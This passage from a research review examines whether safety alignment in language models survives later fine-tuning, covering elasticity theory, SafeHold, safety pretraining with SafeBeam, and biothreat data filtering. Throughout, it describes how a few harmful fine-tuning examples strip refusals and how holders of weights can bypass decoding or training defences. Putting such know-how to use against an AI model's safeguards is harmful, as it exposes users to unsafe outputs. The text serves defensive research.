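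For the proof, Ji and colleagues idealise the model. They represent each dataset as a branching tree of binary tokens and assume that the model captures only the top layers of the tree, with bigger models capturing more of them. They then define a normalised rate for dataset $\mathcal{D}_i$ within the combined data $\mathcal{D}$, where $M$ is the number of end points in the dataset's trimmed tree:

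$$\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i/\mathcal{D}} = \log M - \gamma^{\mathcal{D}_i}$$

The theorem concerns a large dataset $\mathcal{D}_1$, standing for pretraining, a smaller one $\mathcal{D}_2$, standing for alignment, and a still smaller one $\mathcal{D}_3$, standing for later fine-tuning. Let $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is very small. Then, as the amount of later fine-tuning grows,

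$$\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_2/\mathcal{D}}}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma^{\mathcal{D}_1/\mathcal{D}}}{dl}\right)$$

$\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If pretraining used 1,000 times as much data as alignment, later fine-tuning should change the model's compression of the alignment data roughly 1,000 times as much as its compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same force.

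The theorem assumes that the three datasets are distinct and independent, and that the model trains on all of them together. It also assumes that the probabilities in each dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few sequences are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

### Why the smaller dataset changes more

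The published proof takes several pages of integrals, but a shorter argument gives the same ratio without the Pareto assumption. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the average number of bits the model needs per example of pretraining and alignment data, respectively.

1. Before the later fine-tuning, training has minimised the total, $|\mathcal{D}_1| L_1 + |\mathcal{D}_2| L_2$.
2. At a minimum, a very small change in the model leaves the total almost unchanged, so $|\mathcal{D}_1|\,\Delta L_1 + |\mathcal{D}_2|\,\Delta L_2 \approx 0$.
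3. Rearranging gives $\Delta L_2 \approx -k\,\Delta L_1$.

So a small change to the model's weights in any direction changes the loss per example on the alignment data $k$ times as much as on the pretraining data, and in the opposite direction. Which loss rises depends on the direction of the change. If the new data shows compliance with harmful requests, the loss on the alignment data rises.

In this invented example, each item is a harmful request followed by a refusal or a compliant answer. The pretraining set has 100,000 items, 20% of them refusals. The alignment set has either 1,000 or 10,000 items, 90% of them refusals. The attack adds 100 items with no refusals. The model learns the average refusal rate across all the items it has seen.

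| | 1,000 alignment items ($k = 100$) | 10,000 alignment items ($k = 10$) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before the attack | 20.69% | 26.36% |
| Refusal rate after the attack | 20.67% | 26.34% |
| Extra bits per alignment item | 0.00125 | 0.00113 |
| Bits saved per pretraining item | 0.000012 | 0.000113 |

The ratio is about 100 in one case and 10 in the other, as predicted. But using ten times as much alignment data hardly reduces the damage to that data. The main benefit is a higher initial refusal rate. Durability therefore improves if measured by the final level, but stays about the same if measured by the change from the initial level.

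The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Its text describes a smaller normalised rate as better compression, but its formula subtracts the ordinary rate from a constant, so a larger value is better. In the theorem, both normalised rates rise with the amount of new data, whereas in the short argument one dataset gains as the other loses. The discrepancy seems to come from an approximation in the proof, which drops a term as large as the result it gives for the bigger dataset. Restoring that term reverses the result's sign. The ratio still holds after this correction, but dataset size alone doesn't show that alignment data must lose.

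A bigger problem is that joint training is a poor model of a fine-tuning attack. In the invented example, 100 harmful items lower the refusal rate by about 0.02 percentage points, whereas in the 2023 experiments, 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from almost zero to 80%. Real fine-tuning comes last and can repeat the same few examples several times, which gives them far more influence than their number alone would. The theorem doesn't account for this because its result doesn't depend on the order of the datasets.

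### Experiments on reversion

In the first of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and collected answers from each. They then trained later copies on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the answers of later ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A lower loss could also mean that the earlier copies gave more predictable answers.

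In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower after training on the bad ones. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret the steep part as a rebound towards the pretrained model's behaviour, and the flat part as resistance to moving further once the model is close to that behaviour.

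They repeated this with Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and the larger models' performance fell faster at first and more slowly later. They saw the same pattern in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens of pretraining, and in earlier checkpoints from 0.1 to 1.0 trillion tokens. They conclude that elasticity grows with model size and with the amount of pretraining data.

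A simpler explanation is that bigger and longer-trained models tend to learn new behaviour from fewer examples, so they would pick up bad behaviour faster even with no tendency to return to their pretrained behaviour. The levelling off might only mean that they had little left to learn from the bad examples. Ji and colleagues found the same rebound when they trained on bad examples first and good ones second. Elasticity could explain this if the pretrained behaviour lies between the good and the bad, but fast learning explains it equally well.

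A cleaner test would fine-tune on data that favours neither safe nor unsafe behaviour, and would include a model that had never been aligned. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained the Llama 2 base model to follow instructions, varying the number of safety examples in the training data. The table gives harmfulness scores for the models trained with no safety examples and with the full set of about 7,700.

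| Harmfulness score | No safety examples | Full safety set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further fine-tuning | 63.33% | 3.33% | 60 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 75.33% | 64.00% | 11 |
| After Alpaca (harmless) | 55.33% | 32.33% | 23 |
| After Samsum (harmless) | 55.67% | 29.67% | 26 |

Harmless fine-tuning moved the aligned model roughly halfway towards the unaligned one, which is consistent with partial reversion. The harmful examples also raised the score of a model that had no alignment to lose, so some of the damage must be new learning. The safety set still left the model 11 points better off after the attack, and smaller safety sets gave less protection or none. This is in tension with the finding by Ji and colleagues that models trained on more good examples ended up worse.

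### The argument for early data

Together, these results suggest an argument for putting alignment data into pretraining:

1. Alignment added after pretraining is shallow, so a little fine-tuning removes it.
2. When it goes, the model reverts towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining.
3. If the pretraining corpus contains alignment text, the model will revert to aligned behaviour.

There is good evidence that alignment was shallow in the chat models of 2023 and 2024, but it covers only particular training methods. Staged preference training and training on refusals that begin partway through an answer both produce deeper alignment. Shallow alignment also results from gaps in the training data, and pretraining data can have gaps too. For example, a corpus full of stories about trustworthy AI systems might never show one that starts to misbehave and then stops.

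It is less certain that fine-tuning returns a model to its base model's behavior. Hsiung and colleagues' results with harmless data are consistent with this, but Tice and colleagues found no such reversion in a harmless fine-tuning test in 2026. Fine-tuning on harmful data can also make a model more harmful than its base model. On the benchmark that Qi and colleagues (2024) used, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, while the chat model did so 88.9% of the time after the attack. For Gemma, the figures were 85.4% and 81.6%, so the attacked chat model ended up close to the base model. A safer base model gives more protection if attacks only return models to its behavior than if they make models more harmful than that.

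The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a model reverting towards its pretraining will revert to aligned behaviour. Elasticity pulls a model back towards whatever makes up most of its data, and alignment text is usually a small part of a pretraining corpus. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues it was 1%. Alignment text moved into pretraining is therefore still the smaller dataset, and by the logic of the theorem, what the model learned from it should still change most under later training. Korbak and colleagues avoided this problem by tagging nearly the whole corpus, but most later methods change or add only a fraction of it.

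Someone who favours early data could reply that the share of the whole corpus is the wrong measure, because most pretraining text has nothing to do with how an AI assistant should act. If the added documents make up much of the training text on that subject, they could dominate the model's alignment prior despite being 1% of the total. This reply is reasonable and experiments can test it, but it depends on how models generalise from relevant text. The theorem doesn't cover that, since it treats each dataset as a single block.

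Ordinary post-training also routinely overwrites behavior learned in pretraining. It reduced Llama 2's harmful answers from 68.6% to none on the same benchmark. If a few rounds of training can override bad habits learned from trillions of tokens, a few rounds of harmful fine-tuning might override good habits too. In that case, elasticity might help mostly after the attack, by making the model easier to repair.

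Hsiung and colleagues also suggest a reason, unrelated to timing, why early alignment data might last. They chose safety examples by how closely the model's internal representations of them resembled those of the later fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a model trained on 5,000 dissimilar safety examples had a harmfulness score of 39.67%, compared with 44.67% for a model trained on 5,000 similar ones. In the attack with 100 harmful examples, however, the dissimilar set did slightly worse (69.67% against 67.00%). Pretraining documents usually look unlike the conversations used in fine-tuning. If alignment documents in pretraining do withstand harmless fine-tuning, this dissimilarity may be the reason, in which case a developer could get the same benefit by training on the same kind of documents after pretraining.

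### Stronger post-training as a comparator

Ordinary safety tuning is so easy to remove that it is a weak baseline for judging alignment data in pretraining. Developers can also strengthen post-training or protect it during later fine-tuning, so studies should compare early alignment data with these methods too.

SafeHold, the defence that Tian and colleagues propose, is a recent example. It is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's own servers. The company prepares eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal, and adds two terms to the loss at every training step:

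$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The anchor term is the KL divergence between the current and original models at the first answer token for each of the eight prompts. The refusal term trains the model to produce the whole refusal, so that it doesn't begin to refuse and then comply.

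After training on 300 harmful examples, the average attack success rate across five models and three tests of malicious coding was 23.05% with this defence, compared with 47.37% with the best of five rival methods and 95.08% with no defence. The rate was higher with only one of the two added terms, at 71.91% for the anchor alone and 43.34% for the refusal term alone. Anchoring the first token and training only the first token of the refusal gave 61.68%, which suggests that protecting only the start of the response is not enough against this attack.

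The defended models were safer than the originals, which had an average attack success rate of 52.03% before any fine-tuning. SafeHold must be adding safety training as well as preserving the existing training. This may also explain why the defended models' attack success rate fell from 36.33% after one pass through the harmful data to 23.05% after two, since the second pass also repeated the refusals. The models did not become noticeably overcautious, fully refusing only 2.73% of harmless requests in a standard test. They averaged 48.41% on ordinary programming problems, higher than the original models.

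The settings need careful tuning. For one model, halving the weight on the refusal term raised the average attack success rate from 34.75% to 69.65%, and doubling the weight raised it to 59.19%. Even so, eight prompts and a stock refusal made a large difference. Comparing early alignment data only with plain safety tuning could therefore lead researchers to credit pretraining with a benefit that a company could get much more cheaply during fine-tuning.

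SafeHold works only while the company controls the training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can leave out the two extra terms, so for open models the protection has to be in the weights before release. In 2025, the position paper *Foundational Models Must Be Designed To Yield Safer Loss Landscapes* argued that developers should build in resistance to harmful fine-tuning during pretraining. The loss landscape is the surface showing how the training loss varies with a model's weights, and fine-tuning moves the model downhill on it. Developers would shape that surface so that harmful fine-tuning makes poor progress while useful fine-tuning still works, partly through "self-destructing" models and constraints on optimisation.

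This idea is more demanding than adding alignment text to a corpus, because the training would aim directly at resistance. Qi and colleagues (2023) had already pointed to similar work on smaller models and to stricter selection of pretraining data. They expected data selection to reduce the scope and severity of harmful behaviour but not prevent it completely, because models can generalise to behaviour that is mostly absent from their training data.

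## 2025: corpora rewritten and labelled for safety

Data selection determines which pages a model sees but doesn't change their content. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and the companies DatologyAI and Gray Swan AI, used language models to rewrite harmful web pages and turn the worst ones into refusals and moral lessons. They also marked unsafe text with a special tag. Their SafeLM models have 1.7 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as the models Korbak and colleagues trained in 2023, and were pretrained on 600 billion tokens. The team then gave the models assistant training and fine-tuned them once more, which makes this a more direct test of durability than the 2023 study.

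They say that "alignment is not unlearning" because they think late safety training suppresses unsafe behaviour without removing it. They compare a model to an onion, in which post-training can peel away risks near the surface but not those absorbed into the core early in pretraining. If so, a model made safer during pretraining should stay safer after further fine-tuning weakens the effects of post-training.

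### Scoring and rewriting

In an invented 200-word blog post about tram fares, the blogger writes that he hasn't bought a ticket since March, that inspectors rarely turn up, and that people who pay are fools.

The pipeline first gives each page a harm score from 0 to 5, based on the worst feature of the page. A page that suits every audience, including children, gets 0, while hate speech, violent threats and instructions for crime get 5. A minor insult gets 2 and a brief mention of a crime gets 3, so a blog post with both would probably get 3.

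GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample of pages from the FineWeb corpus. For the full corpus, Maini and colleagues used two cheaper scorers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same scoring instructions and a much smaller classifier trained on already scored pages. Each page received the higher of the two scores. Together, the two scorers caught 95% of the test pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored at 1 or above, compared with 10% for Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier.

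Because of this caution, the combined scorer often gives harmless pages a score above 0. Other models that the team tried had the same fault, and one gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The pipeline therefore rewrites some text that was already harmless.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrites the pages that score from 1 to 3. For each page, a randomly chosen prompt sets the format, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between a parent and child. The model's instructions are to keep the main ideas, explain why they are sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. Earlier prompts had produced bland summaries that left out important details.

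A rewrite might turn the tram post into a conversation in which a child asks why a man boasted about riding for free. The parent explains that the man is breaking the law and that other passengers pay for him. A model trained on this version still learns that people dodge fares and that inspectors exist, but the text no longer presents fare-dodging as clever.

The rewritten pages form SafeWeb, a dataset of more than 100 billion tokens. To check the rewriting, the researchers counted harmful phrases in 14 categories and found far fewer than in the original pages. The count can't fall to zero, because explaining a sensitive topic requires naming it.

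### Refusals and moral lessons

Pages that score 4 or 5 go through a different process, in which a language model turns each one into a dialogue where one speaker makes a harmful request and the other refuses. The refusal should give a short reason without judging the person and, where possible, suggest an alternative. The tram post could score 4 if the blogger had also described his method in detail. In the resulting dialogue, one speaker might ask how to travel without a ticket, and the other would decline, explain why fare-dodging is unfair, and mention discounted fares.

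Maini and colleagues often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" in these dialogues with people's names or with roles such as student and teacher. They did this for variety, but it also means that many kinds of characters refuse in the training data, so the model doesn't learn refusal only as a habit of AI assistants.

The Llama model then rewrites each dialogue as moral-education text, a short third-person article like one on an educational website. The tram dialogue might become an article on why public services depend on people paying their share. This presents the reasons for a refusal in the same form as the rest of the pretraining text.

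### The harmfulness tag

The last step inserts a tag into text that the scorers marked as unsafe. Starting from the second word, the algorithm puts the tag before each word with a probability of 5%. The original 200-word tram post would contain about ten tags, for example "I haven't bought a ticket since (tag) March". Safe text never contains the tag. As in the conditional training of 2023, the model learns to predict the tag like any other token.

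Unlike the 2023 models, SafeLM has only a bad tag, and the random positions give it a different use. Because the tag can turn up almost anywhere in unsafe text, the model has to keep estimating whether the text so far is unsafe. For an ideal model that has read the text $y$,

$$P(\text{tag next} \mid y) = 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid y)$$

A predicted tag probability of 2% would mean that the model considers the text 40% likely to be unsafe.

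A long stretch without tags is itself evidence that the text is safe. An unsafe passage has only a 0.6% chance of running for 100 words without a tag, so when an ideal model writes 100 words and no tag appears, its odds that the text is unsafe should fall by a factor of about 170, whatever the words are. The raw probability of the tag would therefore be a poor way to detect unsafe text late in a long answer, but it can still help compare two continuations of the same length.

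### SafeBeam

SafeBeam, the decoding method that Maini and colleagues built around the tag, makes this kind of comparison. Decoding is the process of choosing an answer from a model's token probabilities. SafeBeam adapts beam search, which develops several partial answers, called beams, at the same time. With $k$ beams, each step works as follows:

1. Extend each beam with each of its $N$ most likely next tokens.
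2. For each extended beam, compute the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, keep the $k$ candidates that the model considers most likely as text.

When the answers are complete, SafeBeam returns the most likely one. The table shows an invented example of one step with $k = 2$, for a user who asks how to ride the tram for free.

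| Candidate | Log probability of the text | Probability of the tag | Ordinary beam search | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Just sit at the back…" | −2.1 | 2.9% | Keeps | Drops |
| "Most inspectors start…" | −2.4 | 2.2% | Keeps | Drops |
| "You could ask about…" | −3.0 | 0.4% | Drops | Keeps |
| "Riding without a ticket…" | −3.3 | 0.6% | Drops | Keeps |

SafeBeam drops half of the candidates for every question, even if they are all harmless. If they are all harmful, half of them still remain. It works best when the model already gives a reasonable probability to a safe answer. It also takes a lot of computation because it runs the model on every candidate to find the probability of the tag, while ordinary beam search runs it only on the beams it keeps.

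### What the headline figures measure

Maini and colleagues report in their abstract that safety pretraining cut the attack success rate from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard safety benchmarks. They do not mention there that both figures come from models that had been fine-tuned again after their safety training, or that the lower figure also depends on SafeBeam. The full results are below, with the lower figure given as 8.3%.

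| Attack success rate | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction and safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The lower two rows come from four benchmarks of harmful requests: HarmBench, TDC, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. Base models can't reliably answer requests, so Maini and colleagues rewrote these as openings for the model to complete. A classifier judged whether each output was clearly harmful. Vague or very short outputs did not count as harmful, so a model that became incoherent would look safe.

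After safety tuning, all three versions were below 2%, so there was little difference between them on these benchmarks. The gap reappeared only after the extra fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems with no harmful content. Maini and colleagues describe this as "a round" of training and don't give its length. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used one pass through the GSM8K data.

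Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained models as highly robust, with only a marginal increase in harmful answers. That description is hard to accept for the version without SafeBeam, whose rate of harmful answers rose from 0.7% to 23.0% after training on school mathematics. Even with SafeBeam, the rate rose from zero to 8.3%.

### Slower damage or a lower starting point

The safety-pretrained model still did better than the ordinary one. Its rate rose by 22.3 percentage points, compared with 37.2 for the ordinary model, and ended 15.8 points lower. The two models had similar rates just before the GSM8K training, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had started far apart.

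But percentage points can mislead when rates start so close to zero, so it helps to compare odds, meaning harmful answers divided by harmless ones. Fine-tuning multiplied the ordinary model's odds of a harmful answer by about 39, and the safety-pretrained model's by about 42. The ordinary model's odds were 2.0 times the safety-pretrained model's at the base stage, 2.3 times after safety tuning and 2.1 times after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Safety pretraining therefore roughly halved the odds at every stage, but there is no sign that it reduced the proportional increase from fine-tuning.

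This calculation is rough because a rate of 0.7% may rest on a handful of answers, and a few more or fewer would change the multiples considerably. Percentage points are also valid, since they show how many harmful answers users would receive. But the odds fit a simpler explanation, that early data gave one model a better starting point and mathematics training then damaged both about equally.

The results also look like the reversion that Ji and colleagues call elasticity. Each version ended close to its own base rate. The ordinary model ended at 38.8%, compared with a base rate of 44.1%, the safety-pretrained model at 23.0%, compared with 28.8%, and the version with SafeBeam at 8.3%, compared with 11.6%. Pretraining may have set the level that the models fell back to. But the base models were tested on a different kind of prompt, so the close match could be partly a coincidence.

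The test provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because Maini and colleagues fine-tuned their models on GSM8K, which is benign, and not on harmful or narrowly misaligned data. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested fine-tuning attacks on models of the same size.

### What each ingredient adds

Maini and colleagues trained models on successively richer corpora to separate the effects of the ingredients. Every model then received the same instruction and safety tuning, followed by fine-tuning on GSM8K. These figures don't include SafeBeam.

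| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after GSM8K | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 points |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model worse at resisting harmful requests after fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues think a model that never sees unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

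The team credits moral education with the largest gain, but in their results it produced the smallest. The final rate is 20.0% in their text but 23.0% in the chart and the main results. A fall to 23.0% is an improvement of about two points, which could be chance, since the team reports only one figure for each corpus. Even a fall to 20.0% would be an improvement of only 5.1 points, about half the gain from rewriting.

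Moral education was also added last, after rewriting and refusals had already removed much of the harmful behaviour, and it drew on the same harmful pages as the refusals, so it might have helped more on its own. Testing this would require a model trained only on the safe pages and moral education.

The changes did not noticeably harm general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with the original corpus and 42.9% with all the added data. Individual scores moved a little, with GSM8K falling from 7.0% to 4.7%. Models this small do poorly on several of these tests, so the tests may miss some losses.

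Maini and colleagues also tested whether the models refused too much, using 300 harmless requests on sensitive-sounding topics. The safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one, although they say in their introduction that excessive refusals were a modest drawback. The chart covers only the models without SafeBeam, so it doesn't show whether SafeBeam, which drops half the candidates at every step, makes answers to harmless questions worse.

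### Whether the comparison is matched

Maini and colleagues tuned every model, including the ordinary one, on the same general conversations and two datasets of safety examples, with refusals making up about 10% of the mix. They wanted a strong baseline, so that any benefit from safety pretraining would be in addition to that of normal safety tuning.

This was far less safety data than the safety-pretrained model received. One full pass through SafeWeb alone would fill about a sixth of the 600-billion-token pretraining budget, and the refusals and moral lessons came on top. The ordinary model never trained on any of this material. The experiment therefore compares safety pretraining plus standard safety tuning with standard safety tuning alone. It shows that the added data helped under benign fine-tuning, but it can't show whether the data had to come early.

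A matched test would give the ordinary base model the same documents in a late training run. Using all of SafeWeb would be expensive, but a smaller experiment could give both models the same few billion tokens and vary only the stage of training at which they see them.

The added text may also have made up a large share of the corpus, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if it made up only 1%.

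Maini and colleagues' experiment on the tag comes closest to testing timing. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, the rate was about 8% for a model trained with the tag in pretraining and about 30% for a model given the tag only during instruction tuning. They conclude that safety has to enter during pretraining. But the second model had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which alone brought the rate down to 23.0% in the ablation. Some of the gap must therefore come from that other data. The model with early tags also had far more tagged text to learn from.

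### How much of the protection is in the weights

The headline fall, using the 8.3% figure, is 30.5 percentage points. Safety pretraining with ordinary decoding accounts for 15.8 of those points, and the other 14.7, almost half, appear only when SafeBeam is on.

SafeBeam depends on the weights too, because the model must know when to expect the tag. So the last 14.7 points combine the effect of the tag training with the effect of the decoding method, and the published results don't separate them cleanly:

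| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | Tag training | Decoding | Rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Ordinary | 38.8% |
| No | Instruction tuning only | Not stated | About 30% |
| Yes | Apparently none | Ordinary | 23.0% |
| Yes | Pretraining and instruction tuning | SafeBeam | 8.3% |

The 23.0% in the main results matches the rate for the last model in the ablation, which had no tags, so the main results seem to compare an untagged model under ordinary decoding with a tagged model under SafeBeam. The tagged model was also trained on extra tagged examples during instruction tuning. Its rate with SafeBeam switched off is missing. That rate would also be 23% if the tag helped only through the decoder, and lower if the tag improved the model's ordinary behaviour as well.

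SafeBeam shows that SafeLM kept some knowledge of harm through the mathematics training, because it could only have held the rate at 8.3% if the model still gave the tag a higher probability in harmful text. Like the models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data, SafeLM could still recognise harm after becoming less likely to refuse. SafeBeam uses that recognition, so the model doesn't have to act on it by itself.

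Like SafeHold, this works only while a company controls the model, because anyone with the weights can switch to ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues also found that the best point in pretraining to introduce the safety data depends on the decoder.

The 8.4% figure may also not apply to the released SafeLM models. The model cards for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, the base model, and *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct* list scoring, rewriting and refusal training but not the tag. If those models were trained without the tag, SafeBeam could not use it, and 23.0% would be the better guide to how they behave after benign fine-tuning.

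## Removing harmful text, keeping it, and choosing when to label it

Maini and colleagues (2025) removed every page with any sign of harm from a pretraining corpus, and the resulting model gave more harmful answers after mathematics training than one trained on the whole corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) also removed text before pretraining, but their models withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than models with safeguards added afterwards. The most likely explanation is that O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge of one subject, which a model can't easily regain, while Maini and colleagues were trying to change how a model responds to harmful requests.

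### Filtering out one subject

O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted open models that know little about biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of pretraining data and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, and filtered the data for some of them.

The filter first looks for terms on a list that a language model compiled from documents on the subject. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents, and flags the rest. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and remove only those about the subject. For one filtered model, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. For another, they used the classifier only in midtraining, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%,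 so the list alone removes a good deal of harmless science. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge.

The researchers measured knowledge of the subject with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but many of the answers can be guessed from the choices alone. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three other models each got at least half of the answers right without seeing the questions. The researchers dropped the items that all three had guessed correctly, about a third of the set. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models about 34%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance.

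The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on scientific text about the subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. This differs from harmful fine-tuning as defined earlier, because the text teaches facts and contains no compliant answers to harmful requests. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over post-training safeguards.

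They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Before any attack, circuit breaking suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same training left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

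Other researchers have compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), an unlearned model caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 13 million tokens about the subject, while a strictly filtered model needed 92 million. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a smaller advantage for removing whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as many. In *DETER* (2026), combining filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining more than doubled resistance to fine-tuning compared with filtering alone.

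Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking made the models resist this too, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

The team also mixed documents with false information about the subject into midtraining, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn later. They found no convincing gain over filtering alone, and on several tests the documents raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

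O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens a large attack. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more, so they expect the main obstacle to be getting good data on the subject. The test questions and accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to create.

### Why a disposition takes less to change

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, so an attacker has to supply it. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 unrelated facts, and each has four equally likely versions. Picking out the right version takes 2 bits per fact, and learning one fact doesn't help with the next because they are unrelated. Any training data that restores all of the knowledge must therefore contain at least 20,000 bits of relevant information, and real networks need much more than this minimum.

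Changing a model's disposition can take far less training than restoring filtered knowledge. A typical assistant can already write both a refusal and a compliant answer, so the attacker only has to change which one it gives. In principle that is one bit of information, and ten examples were enough to make the change in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The change also spreads to other kinds of request, so a model trained to help with fraud may start helping with burglary. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' terms, restoring filtered knowledge is a complex task because the program that does it must contain the knowledge, while the program that makes a refusing model comply can be very short.

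Text that teaches a model to comply with requests would be hard to remove from a corpus, because almost any text in which one person answers another's question does this to some degree. *Beyond Safe Data* also argues that models may combine harmless knowledge and skills into unsafe behaviour.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that filtering can build durable protection against precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the corpus, but not against what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests. To test this, they fine-tuned two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, an ordinary one and one trained on a corpus filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They trained each model five times through a set of 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers.

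The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and its advantage wasn't consistent across versions with different added defences. It was also much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several examples of compliance. These results support the distinction, but the attack used 390 times as many examples as the smallest one against GPT-3.5 Turbo. A lighter attack might have shown a clearer difference between the models. The researchers describe the second model only as filtered, so their result may not apply to models trained on rewritten pages and refusals.

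The durability of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is only weak evidence that a disposition learned in pretraining would last as well. Good behaviour could be nearly as hard to remove as knowledge is to restore if it consisted of thousands of separate habits, each of which an attacker had to reverse. But emergent misalignment is evidence against this, because 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to change GPT-4o's answers on subjects unrelated to code.

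### Adding toxic text on purpose

If filtering can't remove a bad disposition, it might help to give the model more examples of the bad behaviour, so that later training has something clear to act on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested this at Harvard with a 1-billion-parameter version of Olmo. Their clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and their toxic text from the forum 4chan. They raised the toxic share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps while keeping the amount of clean text constant, so any harm couldn't be due to a loss of clean text. The corpora ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the researchers trained two models on each.

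They expected toxic text to help because of how models store concepts. A model typically represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap of a concept $i$ by its closest neighbour:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the directions of two concepts, each of length 1. A value of 0 means that concept $i$ has its own direction, and a value of 1 means that it shares one with another concept. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity might lie close to the one for slang, so suppressing toxicity would also suppress slang. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve concepts, the overlap of a rare concept fell sharply as the researchers added examples of it.

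They then looked for the same effect in the language models by training probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations. Each probe had to tell toxic statements from harmless ones using the output of a single attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. The probes' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% toxic data in pretraining than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The average gain was small, but more heads reached high accuracy, and those heads are the most useful for correcting the model.

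The next table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic data, before and after several kinds of correction. Scores for output on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output. Steering pushes the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model generates text.

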